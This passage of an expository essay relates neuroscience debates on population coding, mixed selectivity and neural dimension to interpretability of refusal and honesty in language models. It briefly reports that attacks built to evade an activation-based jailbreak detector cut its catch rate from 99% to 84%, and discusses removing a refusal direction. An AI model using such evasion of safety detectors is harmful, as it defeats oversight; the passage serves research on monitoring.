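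The detector needs access to a model's activations, and the team did not test it on models with 70 billion parameters or more. It may miss encoded requests that the model cannot decode. When attacks were also designed to evade the detector, it caught 84% of 70 prompts, down from 99%. Hu and colleagues also note that their patching shows which activations are enough to cause a refusal, but not which components are necessary for one.

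### When reasoning models settle on refusing

In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse could form while the model reads the prompt or at any point in the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues had four models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then sampled five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the prompt alone settled the outcome, answers from the same chain would vary as much as answers from different chains for the same prompt.

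Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS 20B, the remaining standard deviation was only 0.003, so the chain almost completely determined the answer. But some prompts led to a refusal every time, especially in GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 8B. The experiment cannot show whether the prompt alone determined those refusals or every chain reached the same conclusion.

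The team then chose 32 prompts for which the outcome depended heavily on the chain. They cut each chain after successive sentences and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. A second model trained on the same teacher's outputs responded similarly to these openings. In GPT-OSS 20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually, perhaps because OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought.

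For these prompts, a measurement at the end of the prompt would miss the step that decides the outcome. The early commitment also resembles a system falling into one of two attractors, since early changes matter more than later ones. But the experiment varied the text, not the activations, so the model may simply be staying consistent with what it has already written.

### A new unit or a direction for each position

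An order-blind version of Hu and colleagues' detector provides the most direct evidence on whether trajectories are a new kind of unit. It examined each token and layer separately and kept the strongest responses, so it could not use the order of the states. In Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 99.2%, 80.0% and 98.0% of the three kinds of attack, compared with 98.8%, 85.4% and 100% for the full detector. When the team instead averaged the full detector's responses over all positions, detection of one kind of attack fell from 100% to zero. Most of the benefit therefore came from searching every position for a strong signal, and at most a few points came from the path between positions.

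Even when order matters, a direction for each position may be enough to tell runs apart. In the earlier example, the runs (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) visit the same states in a different order. At the second step, the projection onto the vertical axis is 0 in the first run and 1 in the second, so one direction at one position separates them. More generally, a researcher can join n states of d numbers each into a single vector of nd numbers. A linear probe on that vector is a set of n directions, one for each position.

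The architecture also limits what a path through the layers can add. Within one pass, each layer's only input is the output of the layer before it, so the activations of all tokens at one layer determine the probabilities of the next token, regardless of how the model arrived at them. A snapshot of all tokens at that layer therefore contains whatever will affect the next token, including causes of a refusal that a snapshot of one token can miss, even if no one knows how to read it.

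The stronger claim is that a model's states follow dynamics, meaning that one rule explains many steps and predicts what happens from states the researcher hasn't observed. Such a rule has to account for the state's location as well as its movement. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that movement between layers is not enough to identify the computation without the location. To support this claim, a rule fitted on some prompts should predict the paths for others better than assuming no change does, and should predict the outcome better than separate directions at each position do.

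The trajectory account should also predict the effects of interventions. If refusal is an attractor over tokens, small changes to the activations in the middle of a reply should fade as the model continues, whatever their direction, while changes past some boundary should lead it to comply. Researchers would need to run the text of the altered reply through the model again without changing the activations, because the words already written can also keep the model refusing or complying. Yang and colleagues found such an effect when a chain of thought written under steering still affected compliance after the steering stopped. If the second run gives the same outcome, the text is enough to explain it, and the experiment provides no evidence for an attractor in the activations.

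## Does mixed selectivity rule out reading single neurons?

Supporters of the population doctrine often argue that the single neuron is the wrong unit because neurons in the frontal cortex have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of task variables. If a cell's firing rate depends on which object a monkey saw, when it appeared and what the current task is, the rate alone seems to reveal little about any of the three. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of mixing.

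### Three kinds of selectivity

Suppose a chatbot for professionals should answer detailed questions only in the user's own field. The user is a doctor (a = 1) or a lawyer (a = 0), and the request is medical (b = 1) or legal (b = 0). A neuron's average response r can take three forms:

- pure: r = β₀ + β₁a
- linear mixed: r = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b
- nonlinear mixed: r = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab, where β₃ is not zero

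The last term measures how much the effect of one variable depends on the other. If a medical request raises the neuron's activity by 2 for lawyers and by 5 for doctors, β₃ is 3.

The chatbot should comply when the role and the request match.

| User | Request | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Legal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Comply |
| Doctor | Legal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
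| Lawyer | Medical | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refuse |
| Doctor | Medical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Comply |

A linear readout compares a weighted sum of neurons with a threshold. Four cases allow 2⁴ = 16 yes-or-no rules, and a linear readout of two pure neurons, one for a and one for b, can carry out all but two of them: "the role and request match" and "the role and request differ". Suppose the chatbot refuses whenever w₁a + w₂b exceeds t. It refuses both mismatches only if w₁ and w₂ each exceed t, and it answers the lawyer's legal question, for which the sum is 0, only if t is at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so the chatbot wrongly refuses the doctor's medical question.

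Adding linear mixed neurons doesn't help, because any weighted sum of them is still a weighted sum of a and b. Adding one neuron that computes ab makes all 16 rules possible. For example, a + b − 2ab is 1 when the role and request differ and 0 when they match. An MLP neuron can compute ab as ReLU(a + b − 1).

The example shows why nonlinear mixing is useful to a network, but not that mixed neurons are unreadable. The neuron for ab has a clear meaning, since it is active only when a doctor asks a medical question. A neuron that computed 1 − a − b + 2ab would be even more informative, because its activity alone would give the correct decision. Yet a researcher who averaged its activity over requests would get 0.5 for both doctors and lawyers, and might conclude that it was unrelated to the user's role.

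Linear mixing can be harmless too. If r = a + 0.3b, a threshold of 0.65 identifies the user's role in all four cases. But no threshold works if r = a + b, because a doctor's legal question and a lawyer's medical one both give 1. So a mixed neuron can still reveal a variable if that variable's effect is large compared with the other effects and the noise.

### High-dimensional activity in the prefrontal cortex

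In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues made the best-known case for the value of nonlinear mixing. They analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. After a delay, it either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or looked at the two objects in their original order. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

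Noise makes it hard to measure the dimension of neural activity directly, so the team estimated how many yes-or-no rules a linear readout could carry out. If that number is N, the dimension is

d = log₂ N.

With 24 conditions, the dimension can be at most 24, which corresponds to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, rules. During the delay after the second object, the estimated dimension approached 24 as the team included more neurons. Simulated pure neurons with the same amount of noise gave a dimension below 8, or fewer than 256 rules. For the largest populations, the team had to create additional neurons by swapping the object labels in real recordings.

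The dimension also fell when the monkeys made mistakes. The team could test this only in the recall task, which had 12 conditions, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. The dimension was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could still identify both objects on error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. When the team removed the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, the difference in dimension between correct and error trials became negligible. This suggests the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixing, but a lapse in attention could also have caused both the mistakes and the lower dimension.

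*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result for a rule much like the chatbot's. Mice had to combine two cues to work out which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, cells carried 86% less information about the combination when the mice turned the wrong way. This figure is a per-cell average, so individual cells did carry some information about the combination.

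High dimension doesn't by itself imply that neurons are hard to interpret. Four neurons that each responded to one of the four cases in the chatbot example would support all 16 rules, and each would be easy to read. Rigotti's team ruled out this possibility for the prefrontal cortex because neurons there typically responded to many conditions, but that is a finding about one part of the brain.

### Geometry that generalises

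Being able to carry out every rule is not enough to handle new situations. If each of the four cases produced a random pattern of activity, a readout trained to tell doctors from lawyers on legal questions would have to guess on medical ones.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained a decoder on some conditions and tested it on conditions left out of training, which they call cross-condition generalisation. An ordinary test holds back some trials but trains on every condition, so a decoder can pass it without relying on anything the conditions share.

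The chatbot example shows how the two tests can come apart. Suppose there are two pure neurons and a third neuron whose response is k × ab. With medical requests only, a readout for the user's role has to separate (0, 1, 0) from (1, 1, k). If it puts the boundary halfway between them, it will classify a user as a doctor when

a + k(kab) > (1 + k²)/2.

For a doctor's legal question, the left side is 1. If k is 0.5, the threshold is 0.625, and the readout is correct. If k is 3, the threshold is 5, and the readout wrongly classifies the doctor as a lawyer. All 16 rules are possible with either value of k, so moderate nonlinear mixing can provide flexibility without preventing generalisation.

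In the experiment, two monkeys learned how to respond to four images in each of two contexts. The context switched without warning, which changed the correct response to every image. The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. The eight combinations of image and context can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways. A decoder trained on every condition could learn almost all of these splits, but few generalised to conditions left out of training. Just before an image appeared, the splits that generalised in all three areas included the current context and whether the previous trial had been rewarded.

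After the image appeared, a decoder could still identify the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation there fell to chance. The monkeys still performed well, and the context still generalised in the hippocampus. An animal may therefore be using a variable even if it fails this generalisation test in one area.

Generalisation for context was significantly worse before mistakes in all three areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly. This contrast is weaker than it sounds because, in the two prefrontal areas, both measures fell by almost the same estimated amount, 5 to 7 percentage points, and the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain.

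Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. A decoder could learn all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two equal groups from the network's last hidden layer with nearly perfect accuracy, but only the two splits the network had learned to report generalised significantly. A researcher relying on ordinary probes could have reported 33 other variables that had no role in the task.

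These results favour populations over single neurons, because neurons in the recordings rarely responded to only one variable, yet the population represented several variables in a form that generalised. The results don't show that every mixed population lacks structure at the level of single cells.

### Neurons that fall into classes

If neurons mixed variables at random, they should not form distinct groups. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues challenged random mixing in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), using recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats. A Japanese press release, *適切な意思決定を可能にする神経回路* (2019), describes the task. Each rat smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. One side offered a larger reward, and that side switched every 80 trials. The best strategy was to follow the odour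 when it was clear and choose the side with the larger reward when it wasn't.

The neurons fell into nine groups. *Categorical representations of decision-variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, an earlier version of the work by Hirokawa, Vaughan and Kepecs, matched such groups to variables in a model of the rats' choices, including reward size, confidence in the decision, and a value that combined them. In the final paper, the neurons that send signals to the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, carried this combined value. Value here means how good an option is, not a moral principle. A neuron for combined value is mixed with respect to odour and reward but pure with respect to value, so whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on which variables the researcher chose.

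Other results suggest that distinct classes are unusual. Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed over 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, neurons behaved like specialists in primary sensory areas but were mostly generalists elsewhere. The orbitofrontal cortex may be an exception, since *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* also found classes there, in primates making economic choices. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found both pure and mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. The population's signal for "same" or "different" generalised to new pairs of numbers.

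The brain evidence therefore doesn't settle whether single neurons are worth reading in general, though it makes them a poor default outside the sensory areas. Neurons that don't fall into classes could also still be meaningful individually, because each of a thousand neurons could have a clear but different function.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) describe two such neurons in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. One, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to dog noses and metal poles. The other, in GPT-2 Medium, responded to commas in lists, words such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. They add in a footnote that neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

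Mixed selectivity is relative to the variables in an experiment, while polysemanticity also depends on a judgement about which things are related. The neuron that responds to a doctor's medical question has nonlinear mixed selectivity but isn't polysemantic, because role and request together form one sensible condition. The GPT-2 neuron is polysemantic, but it would look purely selective in an experiment that varied only the commas.

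Superposition is a property of a whole layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks that had to compress several features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how often they were active. When they were usually active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

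The pentagon works because features rarely occur together. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if one feature has a value of 1, its two neighbours will appear to have values of cos 72°, or 0.31, and the other two −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU leaves 0.69 for the true feature and zero for the rest. But if two non-neighbouring features are active at once, the feature between them receives 0.31 from each. After the subtraction and ReLU, it wrongly appears present, at 0.31, while the two true features drop to zero.

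Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. If two neurons represent two features along the perpendicular directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each neuron responds to both features even though there is a dimension for each. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by how much feature directions overlap and whether a decoder can recover the features, not by what single neurons respond to. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this kind of rotation away from the neuron axes as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition.

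Superposition also doesn't require unrelated meanings or nonlinear mixing. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but those features could be related, such as two breeds of terrier. And the mixing in the toy networks was linear, since each coordinate of the compressed activations was a weighted sum of the features.

Of the three ideas, superposition gives the best reason to train a sparse autoencoder. It implies that there are more features than neurons and that only a few features are active at a time, which suits the autoencoder's large dictionary and its penalty on activity. If neurons are polysemantic only because the features are rotated relative to them, the researcher just needs to find the right rotation, which takes no more latents than neurons.

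With nonlinear mixing, there may be no separate features to recover, and a sparse autoencoder may even obscure a shared variable. Suppose an activation of (1, 1) represents a doctor's medical question. Separate latents for "doctor" and "medical" would have a total activity of 2, while a single latent along (1, 1)/√2 would have an activity of only 1.41. If the dictionary has room for this combined latent, the sparsity penalty favours it, although "doctor" is the variable that generalises to legal questions.

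Success with an autoencoder is not strong evidence of superposition either. Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### How polysemantic are the neurons in language models?

Recent work has questioned whether neurons with unrelated meanings are common. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the classic examples. One was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cats and to cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, counting positive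 and negative activations of the same neuron separately. The figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and how broadly one defines a job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promoted the word "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output has one meaning. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

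*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each model needed at each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, explaining one prediction may require a great many of them.

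Others are more sceptical of the whole approach. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. The newer results weaken the assumption that neurons are generally uninterpretable, but they are averages over neurons of all kinds, and those involved in refusals and values could be harder to interpret than most.

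### Shared neurons and single detectors

Chen and colleagues found that safety neurons and helpfulness neurons overlap, which is compatible with every kind of mixing. Their score measures how much training changed a neuron, and a neuron could change under both kinds of training because it adds two separate effects, because it responds to their combination, or because it serves two unrelated functions. Researchers could distinguish the first two by comparing four versions of a model: one with neither kind of training, one with only safety training, one with only helpfulness training, and one with both. If a neuron's activations on the same text are 1, 3, 2 and 4 in those versions, β₃ is 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the effects add. A population in which most neurons behaved like this could represent safety and helpfulness along two separate directions, even if no neuron contributed to only one of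 them.

A polysemantic neuron can still be a good detector if the other things that activate it are rare where it will be used. Suppose a neuron is active for 90 of 100 harmful requests and for 1% of 9,900 harmless ones. It would raise 189 alarms, 99 of them false. If all 99 false alarms came from questions about chess openings, the neuron would work very well in a tax assistant, where such questions are rare, but poorly in a general chatbot.

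### Testing a value direction across conditions

The same problem arises for directions, and cross-condition generalisation is a good way to test them. Suppose a researcher looks for an honesty direction by comparing replies that criticise a bad business plan with replies that flatter its author. The difference in means could represent honesty or just criticism. Testing it on new replies about bad plans won't show which, because honesty and criticism always go together in those replies.

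Good business plans can help distinguish a direction for honesty from a direction for criticism, because the honest reply to a good plan is praise. The honesty direction should still score the honest reply higher, while the criticism direction should score it lower. The criticism direction would therefore score the honest reply higher far less than half the time, which is more informative than a result near chance.

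A fuller test could combine honest and dishonest replies, praise and criticism, and prompts with and without an instruction to be honest. This gives eight conditions and, as in the monkey experiment, 35 ways to split them into two equal groups. A probe might learn most of these splits, so learning the honesty split would prove little. An honesty probe trained on some conditions should also work on the others, and do so better than probes for arbitrary splits. Probes for praise and for the instruction may generalise too, since one population can represent several variables this way.

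The researcher should run the test in both directions. When k is 3 in the chatbot example, a readout for the user's role transfers perfectly from legal requests to medical ones but fails in the other direction. Son and colleagues found a similar asymmetry, with probes transferring much better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way round.

A direction that fails might still have some use, as the context signal in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex may have had, but it would not be a general direction for honesty. If one direction worked for honest praise and another for honest criticism, a subspace containing both would be a better unit, or perhaps two sets of neurons. If neither direction worked beyond the scenarios in which the researcher found it, the label "honesty" would be unjustified, even if they classified the original replies accurately.

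## Is the low dimension in the network or in the analysis?

The claim that refusal needs one direction, or that honesty needs two, is a claim about dimension. Researchers often find that activity in brains and language models varies along far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. The low number may come from the task, the data or the method, though many take it as evidence that the network itself computes with a few signals.

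Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, distinguishes two interpretations of such results. According to the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient way to make sense of complex data. According to the strong principle, it reveals the few signals with which the circuit computes, and the neurons are a noisy means of carrying them.

The principles have different implications for single neurons. Suppose a cell fires just before a mouse turns left. On the weak principle, the cell may well be tuned to left turns. On an extreme version of the strong principle, its tuning is a side effect of contributing a lot to the path that the population's activity follows when the mouse turns left.

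### Two readings of 128 dimensions

Counting dimensions isn't enough to show which principle is right. Humphries illustrates this with a 2019 study in which Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice during spontaneous movement. They found that 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance, and they considered the activity high-dimensional. But 128 is little more than 1% of the number of neurons, so one could also call the dimension low.

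The figure of 128 could be too low, because the microscope took only two images per second. With a time-step of half a second, neurons that fire at slightly different moments look synchronised, which makes their activity seem to have fewer dimensions. In a recording of 95 neurons from a sea slug, Humphries found that the number of dimensions fell as the time-step grew.

The figure could also be too high because the method counted embedding dimensions. The intrinsic dimension may be lower if the activity lies on a curved surface. Humphries therefore argues that there is no true dimension to find until researchers define their terms, including the time-step and the kind of dimension. They must also assume that the dimensions stay the same throughout the recording, although learning and chemical signals in the brain can change how neurons affect one another.

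### Simple tasks and slow changes

The task also limits the count. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) defines neuronal task complexity, which is roughly the number of different activity patterns that could occur during an experiment. It depends on the range of each task variable and on how much the variable must change before the activity changes much. If activity stays similar over 90° of reach direction and over 150 milliseconds, a task that covers 360° and 600 milliseconds allows about 4 × 4 = 16 patterns, ignoring constant factors.

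Gao and Ganguli proved that the dimension of the data cannot exceed this complexity. They also report that recordings from monkeys reaching in eight directions support the view that the task's simplicity causes the low dimension. Recording more neurons in such a task would not reveal more dimensions, but making the task more complex might.

This weakens Humphries's proposed test, which adds neurons to the analysis to see whether the number of dimensions levels off, as the strong principle predicts, or keeps growing. In a simple enough task, the number will level off whichever principle is true, so the test is informative only if the number also stays low as the task becomes richer.

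In 2017, Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham raised the broader concern that apparent discoveries about populations of neurons might be by-products of simpler properties neuroscientists already knew about. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, Li's commentary on their paper, lists the three properties they considered: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time, and correlations between neurons.

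Slow change alone can make neurons look coordinated. Suppose 100 unconnected neurons each change their firing rate so gradually that every rate is a weighted sum of the same five smooth curves. Five dimensions will then account for all the activity, even though no neuron influences another.

As a control, Elsayed and Cunningham generate artificial recordings that preserve the three properties but are otherwise random. If a population-level finding also appears in the artificial data, the three properties are enough to explain it. The rotations in motor cortex passed this test because they were stronger in the real recordings. However, the artificial data keep the correlations between neurons, which determine the number of linear dimensions. The control can therefore test what activity does within a low-dimensional space, but not whether the low dimension is a property of the circuit.

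### What happens with richer stimuli

If tasks limit the dimension, richer stimuli should raise it. Stringer's team found this when they showed pictures to mice. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, the responses had about 30 linear dimensions when the mice saw 32 stimuli, and on the order of 1,000 when they saw 2,800 natural images. Random noise doesn't explain the high number, because the team showed every stimulus at least twice and counted only dimensions along which the responses to repeated showings agreed.

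The variance along the nth dimension fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, and *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar pattern in 166 neurons from macaques. If the variance were exactly proportional to 1/n over 2,800 dimensions, the first 10 would hold 34% of it, but it would take 510 to reach 80%. There is no natural cutoff in such a pattern, so *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that researchers have to look beyond the leading dimensions to understand how the cortex encodes what a person sees.

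High-dimensional activity can come from a low-dimensional process. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics* (Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose state moves around a circle in a plane. Each neuron is on for half of the circle and off for the other, with its own switching points. Two numbers fully describe the state, yet the activity of an infinitely large network of this kind does not fit in any flat space with a finite number of dimensions.

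They also propose a formula for how quickly the variance falls from one dimension to the next. If it is proportional to 1/n^α, then

α = 1 + (2p + 1)/(d − 1),

where d is the number of underlying signals and p describes how each neuron responds to its input (0 for an on-off switch, 1 for ReLU). The formula is a conjecture, but it agreed with simulations. An exponent of 2 could come from two signals and on-off neurons or from four signals and ReLU neurons, so the variances alone do not reveal the number of signals.

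To estimate that number in mice, Schmutz and colleagues trained a model to predict the activity of some neurons from that of others. The model first compressed the input activity into d signals, then predicted each neuron's activity by applying a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of those signals. The table shows how many signals this model and a purely linear one each needed to predict 95% of the explainable variance.

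| What the mouse saw | Nonlinear model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving stripes | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| No stimulus | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Natural images | 93.9 | 48.0 |

For natural images, the linear model used fewer signals only because it explained less of the variance. The nonlinear model's 94 signals suggest that this activity isn't a simple process that only looks complex, although Schmutz and colleagues acknowledge that more data or a different model might reveal fewer. With no stimulus, the two models needed almost the same number of signals, so the neurons' nonlinearity had little effect on that estimate.

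### Evidence that the circuit sets the limit

The best evidence for the strong principle comes from attempts to make neurons produce patterns of activity they don't normally produce. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a cursor with the activity of neurons in the motor cortex. Each day, the team found the low-dimensional space that the activity occupied, then changed the rule by which activity moved the cursor. The monkeys learned the new rule faster and controlled the cursor more accurately when it used patterns within that space than when it required patterns outside it. The space therefore predicted what the monkeys would find hard to learn, which it should not have done if it were only a convenient summary of the data.

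Wärnberg and Kumar (2019) offer an explanation in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*. In their simulated circuits, the connections between neurons determined the low-dimensional space of activity, and learning patterns outside that space required much larger changes to the connections. Humphries still wants to know whether natural learning has the same limits, since controlling a cursor with one's motor cortex is an unusual task.

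Sleep provides another kind of evidence. Cells that track the direction of an animal's head stay correlated with one another when the animal is asleep, when there is no task to limit their activity.

Some neuroscientists go further and treat manifolds as real biological objects. *A neural manifold view of the brain*, by Perich, Narain and Gallego, defines a manifold as the possible collective states of a neural population, given constraints from inside the circuit, such as its connections, and from outside, such as the animal's behaviour. The definition is reasonable, but it includes activity that is low-dimensional only because the monkey's task was simple, so the existence of a manifold is weak evidence for the strong principle.

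Weaker claims about manifolds are easier to confirm. The Transmitter's essay *Neural manifolds* defends the concept, assuming that activity stays on a smooth surface whose intrinsic dimension is smaller than the number of neurons. That surface can still extend through as many linear dimensions as there are neurons. When researchers average over repeated reaches, the response can vary only with the direction of the reach and the time since it began. If the average response is smooth, it therefore needs at most two coordinates, however the circuit works.

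Brain Inspired's *BI 226 Tatiana Engel*, a podcast episode with a neuroscientist who studies such models, opens with the remark that one can always find a low-dimensional projection of complex activity that looks lawful, but that the projection may leave out most of what the circuit does.

Humphries concludes that both principles apply to the brain. The evidence for the strong principle is best in systems that control simple movements or track simple quantities, such as the direction of the head. It is much less favourable in the visual system, which has to represent many things. If language models are similar, we may learn little about values from the answer for a yes-or-no act such as refusal.

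### Similar dynamics from different neurons

Even where the strong principle is true, we may learn little from it about individual neurons. Suppose a network's state moves around a circle and is described by two numbers, x and y. In one version of the network, half the neurons follow x and the other half follow y. In another, each neuron follows its own random mixture of the two. Recordings from either version will show a circle in a plane, but a researcher who looks at single neurons will find neurons specialized for x or y in the first and disorderly mixed selectivity in the second.

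Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026), in *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, show that in models with spiking neurons, circuits with fundamentally different structures can also produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics. According to *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, the selectivity of neurons in these models ranges from ordered to fully random. Pezon (2024), in an earlier conference abstract with the same title as the paper, adds that the number of dimensions needed to describe how neurons differ need not match the dimension of the population's activity.

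So a network can have low-dimensional dynamics and still have meaningful single neurons, and finding well-tuned neurons doesn't refute the strong principle. Pezon and colleagues also found that each circuit structure constrains both the dynamics and the mix of selectivity in its own way. A researcher who measures both can therefore rule out circuits that neither measurement would rule out alone, which is a good reason not to choose one unit of analysis too early.

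### One contrast gives one dimension

The most common method used on language models, a difference in means, always gives a one-dimensional result, because subtracting one average from another produces a single vector even if the activations vary along thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues' evidence about refusal therefore comes from what happened when they removed or added their vector, not from the fact that they found only one.

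Suppose harmless requests produce the activation (0, 0), requests about weapons produce (2, 0), and an equal number of requests about fraud produce (0, 2). The average harmful request is at (1, 1), so the difference in means lies along the diagonal. Both kinds of harmful request have a projection of 1.41 onto this direction, and harmless requests have a projection of 0, so it separates harmful from harmless perfectly. If we remove this direction, the weapons requests move to (1, −1) and the fraud requests to (−1, 1). All three groups still differ along a second dimension, which a comparison of two averages could not have revealed.

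In its simplest form, Gao and Ganguli's limit means that the averages of k groups can differ along at most k − 1 dimensions, so comparing the averages of two groups can reveal only one. Studies of values often also average over all the tokens in a reply. This lowers the number of dimensions further by removing differences between tokens, much as a long time-step removes differences between moments in a brain recording.

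### One direction or eleven

With more groups, the answer depends on how one counts. The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* are an example, again idealised so that each has length one and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5.

Put their dot products in a matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else. Each eigenvalue of this matrix measures how much of the directions' total squared length lies along one of their principal axes:

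- shared axis: 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6
- each of the ten other axes: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The total is 11, so the shared axis holds 6/11, or 55%, and each of the others holds less than 5%. A common summary is the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where λ stands for the eigenvalues. It equals k when k axes hold equal amounts and the rest hold nothing. In this example it is 11²/(6² + 10 × 0.5²) = 121/38.5, or about 3.1. Other ways of counting give very different answers.

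| Way of counting | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Axes that hold more than an equal share | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.1 |
| Axes needed for 80% of the total | 7 |
| Axes needed for 90% of the total | 9 |
| Participation ratio after subtracting the average direction | 10 |
| Axes needed for the whole total | 11 |

The figure of 10 is especially awkward because principal component analysis (PCA) normally begins by subtracting the average. Here the average lies along the shared axis, so subtracting it removes the axis that holds more than half of the total and leaves ten equal axes. Two researchers could therefore both do the arithmetic correctly, with one reporting that refusal is mostly one direction and the other that it has ten equally important dimensions.

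Eigenvalues also don't measure influence on behaviour. The shared axis may be enough to describe whether the model refuses, even though 45% of the total lies on other axes. Those other axes may be needed to describe the reasons the model gives. Whether to use one axis or several therefore depends partly on which aspect of refusal we want to explain.

### Inferring a curve from a plot

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues concluded in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025) that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. They studied six small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, all released before 2025. They recorded activations at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, then reduced the dimension of these activations with PCA, which is linear, and with t-SNE and UMAP, which are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

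The team scored how well each method separated the two groups of prompts. They rescaled each coordinate to the same spread, then subtracted the average distance between groups from the average distance within them. A score of 0 means complete overlap, and the team considers −1 very strong separation. Across the six models, the best scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 for PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 for t-SNE, and −0.65 to −0.89 for UMAP. Because t-SNE and UMAP, the nonlinear methods, always did better than PCA, the team inferred that refusal has a nonlinear structure.

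The inference doesn't follow, because PCA can score poorly even when a straight line separates the groups perfectly. In a two-dimensional plot, for example, all the harmful prompts could be at 1 on the horizontal axis and all the harmless ones at −1, while the vertical axis is normally distributed noise, perhaps reflecting the prompts' topics. A single direction separates these groups without error, yet the noise lowers the score to about −0.45, in the middle of the range that the team found for PCA.

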